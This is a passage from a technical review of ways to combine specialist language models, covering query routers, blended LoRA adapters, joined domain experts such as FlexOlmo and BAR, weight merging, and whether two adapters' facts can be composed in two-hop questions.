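Identical models score 0, and N models with no correct answers in common score log₂ N, so three such models score 1.585. A pool of 112 real models scored 1.62, so by this measure it has about as much variety as three specialists that don't overlap. Fewer than ten of its models supply most of that variety. This is further evidence against assuming that the models in a typical pool are narrow.

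To test the second condition, Huot and colleagues altered each query in five ways, ranging from typos to complete paraphrases and irrelevant additions. They also invented a pool of 15 specialists, each of which answers every question in its own subject and none outside it. On the original queries, nearest-neighbour routers were much more accurate with these specialists than with the real models, but on the altered queries their accuracy fell almost to chance. A language model that chose from descriptions of the specialists was less accurate than one of the nearest-neighbour routers on the original queries, but rewording lowered its accuracy by less than five points.

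The invented specialists exaggerate the damage, because every wrong choice leads to a wrong answer. Huot and colleagues accept that real specialists have overlapping, less sharply divided abilities. They attribute the collapse to small changes in wording that move a query's embedding across a boundary between domains. If so, cross-domain queries should be especially vulnerable, since many of them probably lie near a boundary. Mentioning the glucose monitor before the tax might change which specialist the pharmacist reaches.

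### Queries that don't name their domain

In *Adaptive Minds*, Shekar and Krishnan (2026) had a base model choose among 30 LoRA adapters by reading a description of each. They tested it first on 60 hand-written queries, then on existing test sets that weren't designed for testing routers.

| Queries | Share sent to the matching specialist |
|---|---|
| Hand-written queries | 98.3% |
| Bash commands | 97% |
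| Mermaid diagrams | 96% |
| Regular expressions | 94% |
| Removing personal data | 93% |
| Database questions in plain English | 23% |
| Function calls in neutral wording | 1% |

The hand-written queries contained obvious clues, such as the word "regex" in a request for a regular expression (a pattern for searching text). When several adapters were suitable, any of them counted as correct. In the four test sets with rates of 93–97%, at least 85% of the queries contained one of the specialist's keywords, but none of the queries in the last two sets did. One of the database questions was "Who was Caspar David Friedrich's student?", which the specialist should turn into SPARQL, a language for querying databases of linked facts. A typical function-calling request was "Find me a flight from SFO to JFK".

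The model did more than match keywords, because a simple keyword matcher chose correctly for only 31.7% of the hand-written queries. The low figure for database questions also depends on the set-up, since 95% of questions from the same collection reached the SPARQL specialist in the main results, where the router combined simple rules with the model's choice. Still, 98.3% is clearly a poor estimate of accuracy on queries that lack such clues.

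A cross-domain query can name one domain and only imply the other. For example, "Is a glucose monitor exempt?" contains a medical term but no word that clearly belongs to tax law. A router that relies on vocabulary would probably choose the medical specialist, although the answer depends on a tax statute.

### When the base model should answer

When the router found no suitable specialist, it usually left the query to the base model. Shekar and Krishnan defend this for the database questions because someone who asks who Friedrich's student was wants a name rather than a SPARQL program.

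They are right about that person, but a program that passes the result to a database needs the SPARQL. The base model scored 0% on such questions and the specialist scored 59%. The flight request is similar. If the system has a flight-search tool, the user needs the function call, and a paragraph about airlines is a failure. The right choice therefore depends on how the output will be used, which may not be clear from the wording of the query.

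The router sometimes sends a query to a specialist when it should fall back. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, Shekar and Krishnan had no adapter trained on similar questions. The router still sent 168 of the 198 questions to a specialist trained to write long explanations, and accuracy fell from 33.8% to 13.1%. They attribute the drop to the specialist often failing to mark its final answer in the required format. With a newer base model, routing made no difference to the score. Format also explains some of the specialists' large gains. On a test of legal clauses, the base model scored 0% because it invented its own labels, while the specialist had learned the required numbers and scored 84%.

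The base model is the right choice for a cross-domain query if it is more likely than any specialist to answer the whole question. Suppose it answers 70% of the questions in each domain, and therefore 49% of the combined ones. It would then be a better choice than the narrow tax specialist in the earlier example, which answers 27%, but worse than the broader one, which answers 63%. To make this comparison, a router has to estimate each model's chance of success. Predicting the domain isn't enough, because "tax" is a reasonable label for the question whether the specialist is narrow or broad. A router with these estimates could also decline to answer if they were all low.

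### Routers on unfamiliar subjects

Varshney and colleagues tested whether such estimates still hold when the subjects change. They trained six routers on 4,722 science and technology questions from MMLU-Pro and tested them on 3,503 questions from the humanities and social sciences. In a harder test, they kept Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert-written questions, out of the training data and tested the routers on it. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each router lost compared with the same router trained on all kinds of questions.

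| Router | Science to humanities | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states (Varshney and colleagues) | 0.74 | 11.43 |
| Separate predictor for each model | 0.40 | 26.20 |
| Shared predictor for all models | 1.26 | 12.08 |
| Matrix factorisation | 4.11 | 22.61 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.43 | 6.37 |
| Graph of queries and models | 5.68 | 17.06 |

The paper describes its own router's loss of 0.74 points as the smallest in the first test, but two other routers lost less. More importantly, a small loss is weak evidence that a router can handle new subjects, because a router that ignored the query and always picked the strongest model would lose nothing when the subject changed. On more than half of the questions in the full dataset, all nine models in the pool were right, so the choice made no difference. The best single model answered 82.2% of that dataset correctly, not far below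 the oracle's 89.4%.

The routers' estimates were much less informative on the second, more demanding test. Varshney and colleagues measured how often a router gave a higher estimate to a question that a model got right than to one it got wrong, where guessing would score 50%. Their router scored 64%, and none of the others exceeded 56%. The nearest-neighbour router's small loss of accuracy is also unimpressive, because it had answered only 29.8% of these questions correctly even after training on similar ones.

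Each of these shifts introduces a new subject or a new level of difficulty. One could test the pharmacist's case by training the routers on separate tax and medical questions and then giving them questions that combine the two.

### Blending several adapters for one query

Adapters offer a way around the single choice, because the system can apply several at once. Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026), in *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, do this without training a router:

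1. They collect a few example queries for each task and average their embeddings.
2. They test the available adapters on each task and record the best one.
3. When a query arrives, they compare its embedding with the task averages and keep the K most similar tasks.
4. They convert the similarities into weights that sum to one, and use these to blend the tasks' adapters.

Each layer adds up the adapters' outputs in the usual way, but the weights stay fixed for the whole query. Suppose the pharmacist's question has a similarity of 0.8 to tax and 0.7 to medicine. With a softmax temperature of 0.2, the tax adapter gets a weight of 0.62 and the medical adapter 0.38. Both affect every token in every layer they modify, so later layers can use what each adapter contributed earlier. However, each adapter works at reduced strength, even on the words it suits best.

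On 48 language tasks that each needed one skill, the blends reached 101.2% of the performance of the adapter trained for that task. On tasks with no adapter of their own, they beat the strongest earlier method by 5.2 points. These tests didn't measure whether a blend can answer a question that needs two specialists.

*Brainstacks* (Abu Ayyash, 2026) removes the requirement that the weights sum to one. Each domain has its own gate, which can take any value between 0 and 1 independently of the others. For a query about calculating body mass index, the router set the medical and mathematics gates to 1.0 and the chat gate to 0.59. Some selection is still necessary. When Abu Ayyash switched on all the adapters at once, the model responded to a request to reverse a string of text by discussing mathematical permutations.

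The gates learn from measured results instead of domain labels. For each training prompt, Abu Ayyash measured how well the model predicted the reference answer with no adapter and with each adapter alone, then added adapters one at a time as long as each clearly improved the prediction. For 32 of 33 medical prompts, the best combination was the chat and mathematics adapters, without the medical one. Abu Ayyash concludes that adapters mainly store transferable skills, such as structuring an answer or reasoning step by step, and that the domain label is the wrong signal for routing.

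That conclusion rests on only 33 prompts. They were medical flashcards with short answers, whereas the medical adapter had trained on exam questions, long chains of reasoning and questions about research papers. Abu Ayyash had earlier dropped flashcards from its training data because the adapter overfitted to them. The chat adapter may have been better at predicting the style of a short answer, which lowers the measured error whether or not the medicine is correct. On actual medical tests, the routed system scored 3.5 points below the base model on one and 3 points above it on another. With 200 questions per test, both differences are within the margin of error. The finding supports testing adapters instead of trusting their labels, but it doesn't show that medical questions need no medical specialist.

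*LoRAWeaver* (D Souza, Jackson and colleagues, November 2026) describes a larger experiment that helps show how common the effect is. The researchers also blended adapters for 48 language tasks, choosing a different blend for each layer. They then repeated the test with the task's own adapter removed from the pool. The table shows the average score and the score for coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to).

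| Base model and task | Task's own adapter alone | Blend from the full pool | Blend without the task's own adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, coreference | 53.0 | 63.0 | 64.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, average | 58.2 | 50.2 | 47.7 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, coreference | 76.0 | 69.0 | 60.0 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, average | 62.7 | 56.9 | 54.5 |

In the smaller model, the coreference adapter was a poor choice for its own task, and the blend did slightly better without it. In the larger model, it was the best option for that task by seven points. On average, a task's own adapter used alone beat the blends in both models, and removing that adapter from the pool lowered the blends' scores by a further 2.4 or 2.5 points.

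## Joining separately trained domain experts in one model

An adapter leaves nearly all of its base model unchanged. A builder who wants more thorough specialists can train several complete copies of a model, each on a different domain, and then join them. Unlike EMO's groups of experts, which form while the whole model trains on all the data, these copies are narrow by design, and the builder can run each one alone to see how narrow it is. However, the copies haven't been trained to work together, and the systems in this line of research differ mainly in how they make up for that.

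### Blending the specialists' predictions

Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, first train a "seed" model on mixed text. They then copy it once for each of eight domains, such as US court opinions, and continue training each copy on its own domain. To predict the next token, they run the specialists side by side and blend their probabilities:

p(next token | text) = Σⱼ p(domain j | text) · pⱼ(next token | text)

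Here pⱼ is the prediction of specialist j, and its weight is the estimated probability that the text so far belongs to domain j. Bayes' rule gives the weights without a trained router. It multiplies the prior probability of domain j by the probability that specialist j assigns to the text so far, then rescales the results to sum to one. A specialist that predicted the text well therefore gets a large weight.

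These weights tend to be extreme because the probabilities multiply over tokens. Suppose a question has 20 tokens, both domains are equally likely beforehand, and the tax specialist gives every token 1.3 times the probability that the medical specialist gives it. The ratio is 1.3²⁰, or about 190, so the tax specialist gets 99.5% of the weight. If each specialist has this advantage on ten tokens, each gets half the weight, but if one has it on twelve and the other on eight, the split is 74 to 26. The pharmacist's question might therefore get a real blend, but only if its wording favored both specialists about equally. Li and colleagues found that the weights were sparse in practice, with a few specialists receiving nearly all the weight.

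A blend can still favour an answer that neither specialist put first. If the tax specialist gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and the medical specialist gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, an even blend ranks the second answer highest. Each specialist also receives everything the system has written so far, including words that another specialist favoured. A medical finding can therefore reach the tax specialist as text if the system writes out its reasoning, but not if the system answers in one word.

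Li and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With specialists of 1.3 billion parameters each, the blend scored 13.0 on the training domains and 16.3 on eight new ones, such as COVID-19 research papers. A single model trained on all the training domains with the same number of updates scored 14.2 and 18.4. When they trained the separate models on random shares of the data instead of domains, the blend's scores worsened to 17.4 and 20.4, so the gain came from specialisation, not from the number of models.

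### Copying specialists into a mixture-of-experts model

Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) join the specialists inside the network in *Branch-Train-MiX*. They trained three copies of Llama-2 7B, one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia, and kept the original model as a fourth, general member. The feed-forward parts of the four models, which process each token separately, become the experts in mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers, and a new router in each layer picks two of them per token. The researchers average all the other weights, including attention, assuming they are less specialised. They then train the joined model on all the domains together for another 80 billion tokens.

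Specialized training lowered the models' scores on general knowledge. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, the original model scored 58.5, the mathematics specialist 37.1 and the code specialist 29.9. But the mathematics specialist scored 25.0 on a coding test, up from the original's 12.8, so its training also helped outside mathematics.

The joined model averaged 47.9 across the tests, compared with 43.4 for Branch-Train-Merge using the same specialists and 44.5 for a dense generalist trained on the same data. The generalist uses fewer parameters when it runs, so a fairer comparison is an MoE model whose experts all start as copies of the original model and train on everything together. It scored 46.3 with the same data and 47.3 with slightly more computation than the joined model. Training the specialists separately therefore did not lower scores on these tests and may have raised them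 slightly.

In a shorter run, Sukhbaatar and colleagues froze the experts during the joint stage, and the average hardly changed (34.7 against 34.6). The experts evidently acquired their knowledge during separate training, and the joint stage mainly trained the router and the averaged attention layers to work with it.

The router did not consistently send tokens to the expert trained on their domain. Without a load-balancing loss, it relied on the mathematics expert and hardly ever used the code expert. With the loss, the code expert became dominant for both code and mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, most tokens went to the code expert and the original model's expert. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest this may be because such problems need common sense and simple arithmetic. If so, the router was usefully combining specialists on a single input. But accuracy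 on GSM8K was higher without load balancing (34.6 against 29.8), so the router's choice of experts was not clearly a good one.

### FlexOlmo: specialists that never train together

The joint stage requires everyone's data in one place. Some data owners, such as hospitals or news publishers, may be unable to share theirs, so Shi and colleagues designed FlexOlmo to work without pooling data. When they restricted the joint stage of Branch-Train-MiX to public data, the joined model averaged 40.0, compared with 47.8 for FlexOlmo on the same tests.

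FlexOlmo starts every data owner from the same public model. Each owner builds a small MoE model with two experts per layer, both copied from the public model's feed-forward part. The owner trains only one of the copies and one row of the router's matrix, while the other copy and the attention layers stay frozen. Every specialist therefore learns to supplement the same public expert and to produce outputs that the same attention layers can use. The final model combines one public expert with the trained experts from all the owners. The shared layers don't need to be averaged because they are identical in every owner's model.

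The router gives expert i the score rᵢ · x for a token with hidden state x, where rᵢ is that expert's row. An owner initializes the row to the average of 1,000 document embeddings from a separate model, and training then adjusts it. The public model's row stays frozen. When Shi and colleagues started from random rows instead, the trained rows became very similar, which makes it hard for the joined router to distinguish between the specialists.

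Another problem is that each row was trained only against the public row. Suppose a word from a medical text scores 1.0 on the public row, 1.5 on the medical row and 1.8 on the tax row. The tax owner had no medical text, so training did nothing to lower the tax row's score for such words. The joined model would rank the tax expert above the medical expert for this word.

Shi and colleagues deal with this by adding a negative bias bᵢ to each specialist's score, so that the router prefers specialist i to the public expert only when

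rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r_pub · x

If b is −1, the tax row must score more than 1 higher than the public row on tax text. This pushes training to tie the row to what is distinctive about tax text, so that fewer medical words score highly by accident. Subtracting the same amount from every specialist's score would not change their order, so the bias can improve the choice between tax and medicine only through its effect on training. The bias also makes the public expert the default when no specialist clearly fits.

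An optional last step trains the router a little more, using public documents chosen to resemble each owner's data.

### Four domains in one model

Shi and colleagues first tested four data sets: public web text, mathematics, code and educational text. The table shows some of the results. Its average covers eight groups of tests, four of which the table omits. AGIEval is a collection of 20 tasks from admission exams.

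| System | General multiple choice | AGIEval | Mathematics | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 68.4 | 39.0 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 36.9 |
| Mathematics specialist | 63.8 | 40.7 | 50.4 | 18.1 | 42.5 |
| Code specialist | 38.7 | 29.0 | 6.0 | 22.4 | 27.5 |
| Educational-text specialist | 63.0 | 39.6 | 13.1 | 4.3 | 37.2 |
| One model per query, OLMo as router | 59.9 | 38.7 | 41.5 | 20.7 | 40.8 |
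| One model per query, Llama as router | 64.2 | 39.9 | 21.5 | 17.3 | 40.0 |
| Weighted average of the models' weights | 69.6 | 45.4 | 18.5 | 14.8 | 42.2 |
| Blended outputs (Branch-Train-Merge) | 69.0 | 43.6 | 21.2 | 22.3 | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 71.0 | 45.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
| Jointly trained MoE, same computation | 68.0 | 41.5 | 49.4 | 22.2 | 46.3 |
| Jointly trained MoE, same data | 73.3 | 48.1 | 53.4 | 27.0 | 51.5 |

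The code specialist is narrow. It scores 30 points below the public model on general multiple-choice questions and is slightly worse at mathematics. With such a model in the pool, sending a query to the wrong model can greatly reduce accuracy. The two routers that send each query to one model also failed to use much of the mathematics specialist's ability. With Llama as the router, the system scored 21.5 on mathematics, although it contained a specialist that scored 50.4.

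Coordinated training matters far more than the router's details. Without the optional router training, FlexOlmo averaged 46.7. Removing the bias lowered this to 45.8, and starting from random rows as well lowered it to 44.4. Removing the coordinated training lowered it to 38.8, less than the mathematics specialist scored alone. The joined model could not make use of its mathematics expert, and the mathematics score fell from 51.5 to 19.3.

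The last two rows show a jointly trained generalist for comparison. With the same training computation as FlexOlmo, the generalist is trained on half the data and scores slightly lower. When it is trained on all the data, with about twice the computation, it scores 3.7 points higher than FlexOlmo, with its largest leads in code and in BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Each task has 100 questions, so differences of about a point mean little.

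### When the combination beats every specialist

FlexOlmo scored higher than every individual model on seven of the eight groups of tests, all but code. Its largest margin was on AGIEval, where it scored 45.8 and the mathematics specialist scored 40.7. Shi and colleagues describe such gains as synergy between independently trained modules, which sounds like the ability a model needs to handle an input that spans several domains.

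But a test made up of separate questions can show this gain even if the model never combines the specialists' knowledge to answer a question. Suppose half of an exam is mathematics and half is reading. One specialist gets 60% of the mathematics and 20% of the reading right, and the other does the reverse. Each scores 40% overall, while a router that always picks the better one scores 60%. AGIEval covers 20 tasks, so the gain there could easily arise this way. That gain also doesn't depend much on FlexOlmo's design, since a weighted average of the models' weights scored 45.4.

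A rough calculation from the published scores gives an average of 46.4 for picking the best individual model for each group of tests in hindsight, compared with FlexOlmo's 47.8. In the full version, with seven specialists and eleven groups of tests, the averages are 51.8 and 52.4. Choosing the right model for each group would therefore be enough to achieve most of FlexOlmo's advantage. The rest might come from better choices within a group, from several experts' errors cancelling out, or from combining the experts' knowledge.

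Most of these tests, like those of the other systems in this line, are mixed workloads. They can show whether the joined model keeps each specialist's ability and whether the router selects the right specialist. Failures are informative, since a model that can't use its mathematics expert on a mathematics problem is unlikely to use it on a cross-domain input such as a tax calculation. Success is much weaker evidence that the model can handle cross-domain inputs, because nobody chose the questions to require two specialists.

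FlexOlmo would suit a direct test, because an operator can remove an expert without retraining. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, while its scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed. A researcher could ask a FlexOlmo model with tax and medical experts questions like the pharmacist's, then ask them again with each expert removed in turn. If accuracy fell in both cases, the model would be drawing on both experts. The architecture at least permits this, since the full version runs four of its eight experts on every token, and the combination varies from layer to layer.

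### BAR and the later stages of training

FlexOlmo's specialists learn from domain text. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach of training specialists separately and then joining them to the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Its method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), adds specialists for mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a finished assistant with seven billion parameters.

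Freezing all the shared layers, as in FlexOlmo, didn't work here. A tool-use specialist has to learn new special tokens, which the frozen token embeddings and output layer couldn't represent. It scored 20.3 on a test of tool use, compared with 19.6 for a model with no such training, and 46.4 once Morrison and colleagues unfroze those two parts. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, freezing the shared layers kept the reward flat. BAR therefore unfreezes more of the model at each stage:

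| Stage | What the training changes |
|---|---|
| Further training on domain text (mid-training) | The specialist's feed-forward parts |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | The same, plus token embeddings and output layer |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | The same, plus all other shared layers |
| After joining | Only the router |

The original assistant's feed-forward parts stay frozen as the anchor. The mathematics and code specialists go through all the stages, while the other two are only fine-tuned. Because the specialists' shared layers now differ, BAR averages them when it joins the models. BAR then trains the router on 5% of the fine-tuning data, drawn from every domain.

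BAR averaged 49.1 across seven categories of tests. Retraining one dense model on everything gave 50.5 with mid-training and 47.8 without it. A version of Branch-Train-MiX scored 46.7. Separately trained specialists can therefore come close to a generalist on this mixed workload, and a developer can upgrade one of them without retraining the rest.

However, BAR needs nearly all its experts active on every token. It scored 49.1 with all five running and 48.2 with four, but with three it fell to 36.8, and the mathematics score dropped from 56.2 to 19.5, below the original assistant's 23.6. The router is much better at weighting a full set of experts than at picking a few. Running every expert avoids calling too few specialists for a cross-domain input, but the computation then grows with every domain added.

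The new specialists did little to improve abilities outside their domains. The general reasoning score rose from 29.8 to 30.8 and the knowledge score stayed level, while the chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7. Full retraining also lowered the chat score, to 43.2, so roughly half of that loss probably did not come from the modular design.

BAR also shows little of the synergy that Shi and colleagues reported. It beat every individual model only in mathematics, and by just 0.4 points. Choosing the best individual model for each category in hindsight would give a score of 50.9, compared with BAR's 49.1, mostly because the original assistant is better at chat.

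Even the mathematics average combines a gain on one test with a loss on another. BAR solved 80.8% of the GSM8K word problems, compared with 74.8% for the mathematics specialist, but 31.6% of the harder competition problems in the MATH test, compared with 36.8%. When Morrison and colleagues added the code, tool-use and safety experts to a model with only the mathematics expert, GSM8K rose from 75.8% to 80.8% and MATH fell from 40.0% to 31.6%. They conclude that the experts don't interfere with one another, which holds for the category average but not for MATH. The gain on word problems may come from combining skills, since these problems require careful reading as well as arithmetic. On competition problems, the other experts seem to have weakened the mathematics expert's contribution.

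### Interference from averaging weights

Averaging all the specialists' weights into one model of the original size is the least compute-intensive way to join them. The merged model needs no router and takes no more compute to run than one specialist. But weights work in combination, so averaging two good models can produce a bad one.

Averaging the weights of separately trained specialists is safest when they started from the same point and haven't moved far from it. For example, a network that multiplies its input x first by a and then by b outputs 4x both when a = b = 2 and when a = b = −2. Averaging those two versions gives a = b = 0, so the output is always 0. But if two specialists start at (2, 2) and training moves them only to (2.1, 2) and (2, 2.1), both output 4.2x and their average outputs nearly the same, 4.2025x.

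When Li and colleagues averaged the parameters of eight specialists trained without a shared seed phase, perplexity rose into the thousands, even though the specialists had started from the same random parameters. With a seed phase, an equal average of the largest specialists reached a perplexity of 18.0 on the training domains, still worse than the generalist's 14.2. Weighting each specialist by the estimated probability of its domain lowered perplexity to 13.4, close to the 13.0 achieved by blending the specialists' outputs. However, the weighted average has to suit one target domain, so it loses some of the generality that makes a single model attractive.

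Mid-training moves specialists much further apart. When Morrison and colleagues averaged mid-trained specialists, the merged model scored 6.5 overall. It scored 0.0 on MMLU, where guessing would score about 25, so it had evidently stopped giving valid answers. Averaging specialists without mid-training gave an overall score of 36.9, modestly better than the original assistant's 31.3.

In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) collected 12 published fine-tuned versions of each of four base models, made for many different purposes, and merged them in various combinations. The simplest method, which adds the average of the fine-tuning changes to the base model, improved on the base model by about one percentage point when all 12 versions were merged. The changes pointed in nearly unrelated directions and largely cancelled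 out, so the merged model stayed close to the base model. Some more elaborate methods moved the weights much further and lowered performance, in one case by more than five points on average.

Hitit and colleagues also tested medicine and mathematics. For two sizes of the Qwen3 model, they merged three medical versions, three mathematical versions, and all six together. With the larger model, the merge of all six did about as well as the medical merge on medical tests and the mathematical merge on mathematical tests. The smaller model gave similar results, though a few methods showed larger gaps. They conclude that merging clearly separate domains causes negligible interference.

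That may be too optimistic. The comparison is between two merged models, so it doesn't measure how much of the individual specialists' skill survived merging. If averaging three medical models already brings them back near the base model, adding three mathematical ones can do little further damage. The medical and mathematical questions were also separate, which makes this another mixed workload. A question about adjusting a drug dose for a patient's weight and kidney function would better test whether the merged model can use both skills at once.

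### Two scripts for one language

*MixtureKit* (Chamma, El Herraoui and Shang, 2025) comes closer to such a test. Speakers of Egyptian Arabic write it in both Arabic script and Latin letters. The team trained one copy of a four-billion-parameter model on each script and joined the copies using the Branch-Train-MiX method. They then tested transliteration, which means converting text from one script to the other, so each input involves both specialists' domains. The scores measure how many short runs of characters the output shares with a reference answer.

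| Model | Transliteration | Translation of short texts |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic-script specialist | 26.2 | 52.7 |
| Latin-script specialist | 80.6 | 31.3 |
| Dense model, 4 billion parameters | 80.4 | 52.0 |
| Two specialists joined | 83.9 | 53.7 |
| Dense model, 12 billion parameters | 81.0 | 53.5 |

The joined model beat both specialists and both dense models. But the Latin-script specialist alone was nearly as good at transliteration, so the task hardly depended on the other specialist. The joined model also uses about six billion parameters per token, 50% more than a single specialist, and Chamma and colleagues trained it further on instructions and preferences after joining it. Either the extra parameters or the extra training could explain a three-point gain. A cleaner test would use a task that both specialists fail alone and give the joined model no further training on it.

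## Whether knowledge held by two specialists can be combined in one answer

A question that needs facts about both marriage and residence is a cleaner test than two scripts for one language, because neither specialist can answer it alone. In *Position*, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained one LoRA adapter on who is married to whom and another on where those people live, then asked the combined model where a given person's spouse lives. The model has to find the spouse and then look up the spouse's home, which researchers call two-hop reasoning. The pharmacist's question has a similar form, because someone must establish what kind of device a glucose monitor is before applying the tax rule.

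### Two facts in two adapters

Chen and colleagues made up the facts so that no base model could have learned them already. One version of the test has invented names and places, another has invented names and real cities, and another has real people in false pairs, such as Barack Obama married to Madonna. Each version contains 100 chains of person, spouse and city. The researchers wrote 50 phrasings for each relation and reserved two for the test.

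The study used six base models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and combined the adapters either by averaging their weights or by using Arrow. Arrow weights the adapters separately for each token, according to how closely the token's internal state matches the main direction of each adapter's update. The table gives the range of accuracy on two-hop questions across all models and versions.

| Adapters in use | Accuracy |
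|---|---|
| Marriage adapter and residence adapter, averaged or with Arrow | 0–8.8% |
| One adapter trained on both marriages and residences | 0–10.9% |
| Marriage, residence and direct-answer adapters, with Arrow | 19–100% |
| One adapter trained on the two-hop answers directly | 100% |

Familiar names raised accuracy only when the pool included the direct-answer adapter, which already holds the answer, so the router just has to find it. With that adapter in the pool, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model using Arrow scored 70% with invented names and places, 83% with invented names and real cities, and 100% with real names. With only the marriage and residence adapters, the same model scored 6–8% regardless of the names.

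The adapter in the second row of the table holds both sets of facts in one component, with no router and nothing to merge, yet it fails about as badly as the pair of specialists. So dividing the knowledge between two specialists can't be the only cause of the failure.

### Why the sum of two updates is a mixture

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem for a very small network. It has one layer, and its output is Wh, where h is the internal state after reading the question and W is a matrix that the adapter can change. Suppose an adapter has to change the answer to "Ana's spouse" from Ben to Carl, and v is the internal state for that question. The smallest rank-one update that does this is

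ΔW = (carl − ben) vᵀ / ‖v‖²

Here "carl" is a list of numbers with a 1 in Carl's place and 0 everywhere else, and "ben" is the same list with the 1 in Ben's place. The proof uses the fact that a rank-one update has the form pqᵀ. The update has to turn v into carl − ben, so p must point along carl − ben. Any part of q at right angles to v would make the update larger without changing what it does to v, so in the smallest update q must point along v.

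For a different question with internal state u, the update adds (carl − ben) multiplied by (v · u)/‖v‖², so its effect depends on how much the two questions overlap.

A simplified example, which leaves out the network's non-linear step, shows the consequence. Give the words "Ana", "Carl", "spouse" and "lives" one coordinate each. The last word of a question counts fully, and the earlier words share a weight of 1:

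- "Ana spouse" is (1, 0, 1, 0)
- "Carl lives" is (0, 1, 0, 1)
- "Ana spouse lives" is (½, 0, ½, 1)

In the base model, Ana is married to Ben, who lives in Rome, so the model gives Rome a score of 1 on the two-hop question of where Ana's spouse lives. The marriage adapter changes Ana's spouse from Ben to Carl, and the residence adapter changes Carl's home from Lima to Oslo, so the correct new answer is Oslo.

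The two-hop question has an overlap of (½ + ½)/2 = 0.5 with the marriage adapter's question and 1/2 = 0.5 with the residence adapter's. Adding both updates gives Rome 1, Carl and Oslo 0.5 each, and Ben and Lima −0.5 each. The model still answers Rome, and the updates have raised Carl, a person, as much as Oslo, a city.

Tripling the weight of the residence adapter would raise Oslo to 1.5 and make the answer correct, but for the wrong reason. Carl appears nowhere in the question, so the adapter is responding to the word "lives". If someone asked where Dora's spouse lives, the adapter would again add 1.5 to Oslo and override the right city. Chen and colleagues argue that the same problem affects Arrow and methods that learn the weights, since they only rescale the same two contributions.

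The researchers acknowledge that the theorem covers a single layer. It does not rule out a deeper network that identifies Carl in an early layer and looks up his home in a later one. The evidence about real language models comes from the experiments.

### Facts that a model can state but not use

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) investigated why the extra layers help so little. Each adapter taught a model one new fact, for example that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. The model then had to name her country's head of state, a fact it could know from its original training. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters recalled 97–100% of the new facts and knew 86–91% of the facts needed for the second step. If errors on the two steps were independent, the models should have answered at least 83% of the combined questions correctly. They answered about 30% correctly,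 a composition gap of more than 50 percentage points. When the questions relied on the original facts instead of the new ones, the same models answered 51–54% correctly.

According to Shi, the model looks up the head of state using its internal representation of the phrase "the country she is a citizen of", starting in the middle layers. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to output "Japan" but leaves that representation about as far from the one for Japan as before. Models trained on the bare facts or on practice questions gave the intermediate answer in 25–56% of their errors, such as "Japan" when the question asked for a head of state. This resembles the mixture in the theorem, where Carl's score rises although the question asks for a city.

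To test the explanation, Shi replaced the internal state for the phrase, in one middle layer, with the base model's state on reading the word "Japan". Accuracy on sentence-completion questions rose from 21–28% to 35–55%, depending on the model and the training method. Shi then built this into training with an extra penalty,

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

where h is the model's state after reading the phrase and e is the base model's state after reading the name of the new country. Models trained this way answered 62–71% of the combined questions, more than they managed with their original facts, although the training included no two-hop questions. The second fact always came from the base model, however. Training both a marriage adapter and a residence adapter with this penalty would show whether the method also works for two specialists.

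Ordinary single models also have trouble with two-hop questions when they have to answer without writing out the steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that the ability to do this only begins to appear in models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Even in those models, most of the advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that later layers often don't use the intermediate entity even when earlier layers have retrieved it.

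Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained models on artificial facts. A standard transformer answered almost no two-hop questions whose intermediate entity had appeared in no two-hop training example. The researchers then designed networks that run the same layers twice and pass the intermediate entity to the second pass as if it were an input word. Two of the three versions answered these questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer. When they were trained to predict every token, as language models are, their accuracy rose and then declined.

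### Teaching adapters to write out the steps

Prompting the model to reason step by step didn't make the marriage and residence adapters work together, but changing their training data did. Chen and colleagues gave both adapters extra training material, which they call a bridge, about invented people who don't appear in the test. It contained single facts and worked answers that name the spouse, then the spouse's home, then the conclusion. The table shows how accuracy on real names depended on this material when Arrow combined the adapters. The ranges cover the six base models.

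| Extra training material | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 1–8.8% |
| Single facts and worked answers, in both adapters | 73.5–95.1% |
| The same, but without the written steps | 1–11.8% |
| Single facts and worked answers, in the marriage adapter only | 8.8–12.7% |
| Single facts and worked answers, in the residence adapter only | 10.8–35.3% |
| Worked answers only, in both adapters | 40.2–87.3% |
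| Worked answers for other pairs of relations, with their single facts | 43.1–92.2% |

For the last row, the marriage adapter was trained to find where a person's spouse studies, and the residence adapter was trained to find where a person's child lives. Neither was trained on an example that went from a spouse to a home. The adapters mostly needed to learn to write out the intermediate answer. Once the spouse's name is in the text, the residence adapter can answer the remaining question.

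The method of combining the adapters also mattered a lot. With plain averaging, the full bridge reached only 2–14.7%. Arrow can probably switch between adapters from one written step to the next, while averaging runs both at half strength throughout.

Familiar names mattered here. When the test used invented names and the bridge used real ones, accuracy with Arrow was only 5–11% for the three Qwen models, but 42–65% for three models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, which writes long chains of reasoning before it answers.

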